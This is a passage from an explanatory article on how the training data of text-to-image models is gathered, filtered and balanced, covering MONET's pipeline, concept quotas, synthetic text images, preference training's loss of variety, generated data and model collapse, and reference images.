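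*LLaDA-Image* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses the four groups, but only for the captioned images in the later stages of training. Over 90% of its 220 million training samples had no captions. For these, a fixed network converts each image into numerical features and hides some of them, and the generator learns to produce the image from the rest. Most of what the model learns about how things look therefore comes from images outside the published plan. Microsoft's *Lens* (2026) instead divides its 800 million images by source: public real images, public AI-generated images, private data with many posters and slides, and text that a program drew on random backgrounds.

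The measured shares also depend on the tool used to classify the images. Aubin and colleagues sorted their own dataset, MONET, with two tools. With an object detector limited to the 80 COCO categories, of which only "book" counted as design, people made up 35.3% and design 2.1%. With CLIP, which chose from about 2,700 categories, the shares were 22.5% and 9.3%. They prefer the CLIP figures and call the overall mix consistent with Qwen-Image's, although Qwen-Image's share of design is almost three times as large as MONET's and its share of people is little more than half as large.

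### From 2.9 billion pairs to 103.8 million

MONET is a useful example of a whole pipeline because Jasper, the company that built it, published the image count after each step. Jasper began with nine collections, including LAION's English image-text pairs and COYO, another large web dataset. Three of the nine consist of AI-generated images.

| After this step | Image-text pairs left |
|---|---|
| Gathering the nine collections | 2.9 billion |
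| Removing small and low-scoring images from LAION and COYO, and copies within each collection | 121.1 million |
| Removing unsafe images | 118.6 million |
| Removing copies across collections and near-copies | 111.5 million |
| Removing remaining small images, stock-photo sites and watermarks | 103.8 million |

The first round of filtering removed about 96% of the pairs. It kept only images of at least 512 × 512 pixels that scored at least 5 on LAION's aesthetic predictor, the cut-off Stable Diffusion's developers had used. The later steps together removed only 14% of what remained.

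Because the aesthetic filter applied only to LAION and COYO, it also changed the balance between sources. About one in 45 LAION pairs remained. Two collections of Flickr photographs supplied under 1% of the original pairs but make up 18% of the final set.

To find near-copies, the builders used a network that converts each image into 512 numbers. When two images had a cosine similarity above 0.75, they kept only one, preferring higher resolution and a higher aesthetic score. This method catches crops, mirror images and changed backgrounds, which simpler methods often miss, so it might remove some of the nearly identical shop pictures that Webster found models reproducing.

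To test the pipeline, Aubin and colleagues trained one model on MONET and another of the same design on 103.8 million images drawn at random from the original pool. The MONET model did better on GenEval, on a measure of how well pictures match their captions, and on aesthetic score. The aesthetic result is partly circular, since the filter had selected images by an aesthetic score. The researchers also tested all the pipeline's steps together, so we can't tell which of them helped. GenEval covers only 80 everyday objects, so it wouldn't detect the loss of rare ones.

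Filtering didn't remove the geographic skew of web data. European and North American settings still dominated a sample of about 5 million MONET images.

### Finding and filling gaps

A plan with four groups is too broad to show whether a dataset lacks a specific object, such as an ocarina. *WeLM-Image* (2026), a report from the WeChat Vision team at the Chinese company Tencent, describes a much finer method. The team first filtered about 5 billion images down to 0.6 billion. It then compiled a vocabulary of things an image can show, drawing on a Chinese thesaurus and WeChat's knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. It used language models to remove abstract and ambiguous words, merged synonyms, and arranged the remaining concepts in a hierarchy much like WordNet's.

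For each concept, a program searches the 0.6 billion images. It then matches every image it found against the whole vocabulary and gives priority to images on which both searches agree. Each concept has a quota, and no image counts towards two concepts. If all concepts had the same quota $Q$, and the pool held $n_c$ suitable images of concept $c$, that concept's share of the training set would be

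$$\frac{\min(n_c, Q)}{\sum_j \min(n_j, Q)}$$

Suppose the pool has 20 million pictures of dogs and 2,000 of ocarinas (both figures are invented). Under random sampling, the model would train on 10,000 dog pictures for every ocarina picture. A quota of 5,000 pictures per concept would reduce that to 2.5. But the quota doesn't add any ocarina pictures, so the model would still have only 2,000 to learn from. The program therefore lists the concepts that fall short of the quota, and the team searches for more images of them using other names and descriptions.

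The team grouped hundreds of millions of images by appearance to find kinds of picture that have no settled name. A group that matches nothing in the vocabulary can become a new concept. The system still cannot detect anything absent from both the vocabulary and the image pool.

Tests during training can also reveal gaps in the data. WeChat's team uses failures in these tests to adjust the filters, searches, quotas and mixture. FireRed's developers do something similar for image editing, where each training example pairs two images with an instruction such as "remove the hat". When the model does badly on one kind of edit, they count the similar instructions in the training data, which helps show whether the failure comes from a lack of data or something else. If there are few, they search for suitable images and make new pairs from them.

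Developers disagree about when to balance the data. *FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report* argues against balancing at the start, because this might discard rare but valuable concepts, and describes sampling equally from groups of similar images later. WeChat's team uses quotas in the first phase. Neither team reports a test against the alternative when describing its choice. The best evidence that balancing helps comes from smaller experiments, such as i1's equal weighting of datasets and the trials with pianos and submarines.

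### Text drawn by a program

Chinese has about 3,000 common characters and over 5,000 rare ones that seldom appear in natural images, according to the *LongCat-Image Technical Report*, from the delivery company Meituan. A program can draw any character in a font as often as needed, and it can copy the text it drew into the caption without error.

The Qwen team makes training images of text in three ways. The simplest puts paragraphs on a plain background, and the program discards any paragraph containing a character the font lacks. The second places text on paper or a wooden board and inserts it into a realistic scene, which another model then captions. The third replaces the words in templates for slides and user interfaces, to teach layout as well as spelling. Plain pages may not be enough, since the i1 project got poor results from images of handwriting on virtual paper. The Qwen team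 doesn't report separate tests of the three methods.

LongCat's developers made over 10 million images of text on simple surfaces such as paper, glass and blackboards. They monitored the model's accuracy on each character during training and showed it the difficult ones more often. Training on these images improved the model's spelling but made its pictures less harmonious overall, so the developers removed them before the end of the first training phase. The report presents these effects as an observation and gives no figures for a model that kept the images.

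Microsoft's *Lens* reports a more controlled test of the last stage of training, when a model draws pictures from a set of prompts and learns from the pictures' scores. Leaving out prompts that ask for text in the picture lowered word accuracy on one benchmark from 0.869 to 0.832. Alibaba's Ovis team used only such prompts in its final stage (*Ovis-Image Technical Report*, 2025). The *Lens* result supports including these prompts, but it doesn't show that a model should train on nothing else in that stage.

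### How the last stages narrow the style

Developers train most models on hundreds of millions of images, then briefly on a small set chosen for its looks. Meta's Emu made this approach well known in 2023 with a few thousand hand-picked images. FireRed's training data shrinks from 105 million samples in the first stage to 100,000 in fine-tuning and 20,000 in the final stage. By then the model can already produce images in many styles, so the last samples mainly change which styles it tends to produce.

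The criteria for these sets are narrow. Qwen-Image's annotators look for clear, bright, detailed and photorealistic images, while LongCat's experts judge composition, lighting, colour and emotional expression. Ma and colleagues generated one to three candidates for each prompt, kept the one with the highest aesthetic score, and later discarded images that scored 5.5 or less. A dim, flat snapshot of a kitchen is unlikely to pass any of these tests, even if it shows the room accurately.

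LongCat's developers also limited art to about 0.5% of the images in the first phase and later raised its share to 2.5%. They say that too many illustrations and cartoons early on teach a model simplified patterns and worsen the photographs it generates, but they publish no figures for this effect. By comparison, Ren and colleagues estimated that about a third of the LAION subset used to train Stable Diffusion contained artwork. Qwen-Image's 27% for design includes paintings, but also posters and slides.

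Many developers then train on preferences. In one common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model draws several pictures for the same prompt and a reward model scores each one, often by predicting how much people would like it. Training makes picture $i$ more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

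Suppose four portraits score 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, and the last is dark and unusual. Their advantages are about 0.8, 0.8, 0 and −1.6, so the model learns to avoid dark portraits even if nothing is wrong with this one. Because the formula divides by the spread of the scores, 0.71, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.68 would give the same advantages, so small differences in the reward model's scores can affect training as much as large ones.

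Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the earlier model $p$. With a fixed reward $R$ and a penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal result is

$$p^*(x \mid c) \propto p(x \mid c)\, e^{R(x,c)/\beta}$$

If two kinds of portrait start out equally common and their rewards differ by 0.1, the favoured kind rises to 73% at $\beta = 0.1$ and to over 99% at $\beta = 0.02$. Without a penalty, the best strategy is to draw only the highest-scoring picture.

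### Measuring the lost variety

Several recent studies find this loss. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) shows models drawing nearly identical characters from similar viewpoints after GRPO training. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025), two popular versions of GRPO scored very well on a model of human preference, but their scores on a test of variety dropped significantly. A developer who watched only the preference score would have seen steady improvement and missed the loss of variety.

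*Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) studies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse pictures. Standard DPO produced less varied pictures than the paper's method throughout training, and the gap widened over time. The comparison alone doesn't show how much variety each method lost relative to the original model.

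Some of the loss of variety is avoidable. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) rewards variety during training and varies the prompts. When its pictures met the training goal as well as those from the comparison methods, they were between 4% and 81% more varied. A model may also retain some variety that rarely appears in its pictures. *It's Never Too Late* (2026) recovered some of it from SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, by optimising the starting noise without changing the model.

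These papers all propose remedies, so the researchers had a reason to look for cases where ordinary training does badly. Their scores measure how varied the pictures are but don't show which styles, people or places have disappeared. But LongCat's developers had the same concern and built their editing model from a version saved before fine-tuning and preference training, because the later versions had become too narrow to learn new tasks well.

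Broader prompts might limit the damage. Microsoft wrote 8,406 prompts for its final stage across ten categories, including animals, food and fictional worlds. The model scored 0.916 on GenEval after training on a quarter of them and 0.930 after training on all of them. The gain is small, and GenEval measures accuracy rather than variety.

### Training on generated images

Many open datasets include generated images because they are cheap, clean and closely matched to their prompts. About 13% of the images in MONET are generated, as are nearly all of those in Fine-T2I. LongCat's developers removed generated images from the first two phases of training, apart from a small set made to cover rare concepts, because they had found that even a small fraction gave the output a "plastic" or "greasy" texture.

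Aubin and colleagues trained six models on different proportions of ImageNet photographs and images from the generator FLUX.2-klein. They measured variety by generating ten pictures for each of 2,000 prompts and comparing them with one another.

| Generated images in the training set | FID (lower is better) | Variety (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 8.3 | 0.59 |
| 25% | 8.0 | 0.59 |
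| 50% | 7.6 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 7.2 | 0.59 |
| 100% | 15.0 | 0.47 |

Variety fell only when no photographs remained, and keeping a quarter of the images real was enough to preserve it. Neither measure is designed to detect plastic-looking skin, which may explain why this result seems to contradict LongCat's experience. The difference between mixtures may also take longer to appear. Chen and colleagues found that a mixture with mostly real images improved more slowly on benchmarks at first but led to more realistic pictures in the end. They kept real images above 70% throughout fine-tuning, but said they hadn't compared mixtures exhaustively.

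The MONET experiment covers only one round of training on another model's output. If each new model trains on pictures from the one before, small losses can accumulate, an effect researchers call model collapse. Suppose, for illustration, that every model produces a rare kind of picture at 80% of its share in the training set. If each model trains only on its predecessor's output, the share falls to 11% of the original after ten rounds. A rare kind of picture can also disappear by chance. If it makes up one in a million of a model's output, a random sample of a million images has a 37% chance of containing none, leaving the next model no example to learn from.

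Now suppose that a fraction $r$ of each training set consists of real images with the original share $s_0$. The share $s_t$ after round $t$ changes according to

$$s_{t+1} = 0.8\,\big(r s_0 + (1-r)s_t\big)$$

With $r = 0.25$, it settles at half of $s_0$ instead of falling towards zero. Real images can therefore stop the collapse without fully restoring what each model tends to leave out. This assumes the real images still contain the rare kind, so filtering it out of them would undo the protection.

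### Reference images and web search

A user can also supply a picture of the thing the model should draw. WeChat's model accepts any number of reference images along with the prompt. One network extracts the content of each reference, such as its objects and layout, and another preserves the visual detail. The generator can use both at every denoising step. If a user supplies a photograph of a new lamp, the generator doesn't need to have stored the lamp's appearance in its parameters.

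A model's ability to use references depends on its training data. A model trained only to transfer clothes, for example, might not be able to use a floor plan. The WeChat team built several hundred thousand examples with two to four references each, covering 18 tasks such as trying on clothes or placing a product in a scene. Each reference has a specific role, such as supplying a person's identity, a garment, a style or a layout. These examples made up 4% of the mixture in the second training stage, 8% in the third and 10% in fine-tuning.

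One photograph of a lamp also shows only one side of it and doesn't show how it folds. The model has to infer the back from other lamps in its training data. Models also don't always follow a reference. In Cazzaniga's clock test, Google's Nano Banana Pro got only one picture in nine right, even when given a drawing of the dials.

Some commercial systems, including Nano Banana Pro, can search the web before drawing. If the search returns text, it works like prompt rewriting and helps only when the model can draw what the words describe. If the system can pass a photograph it finds to the model, the model can use it as a reference for something missing from its training data. But the search can return the wrong thing, as it did for ImageNet's "sunglass" category, and it can't find images of things that nobody has photographed and put online. A good test of either method would use photographs,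 taken from several sides, of objects that first appeared after the model's training data was collected.

### What developers keep private

*FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report* calls Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.0 "black boxes". But ByteDance has disclosed something about its data, since Ma and colleagues used the Seedream and Qwen-Image reports to plan their categories. No comparable breakdown appears to be public for Nano Banana Pro, OpenAI's GPT-Image or Midjourney.

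Companies that publish their models usually don't release their fine-tuning images. Ma and colleagues note that good ones often cost over 10 dollars each and come with licences that forbid sharing them. Alibaba's detailed report on Qwen-Image gives the share of each of its four data groups but doesn't include the images, and Tencent's describes its quotas without listing them. When one of these models fails to draw something, outsiders can't check whether the data lacked it, the captions never named it, or later training made it rare in the model's output. With an open dataset such as MONET, they can at least search the images and captions.
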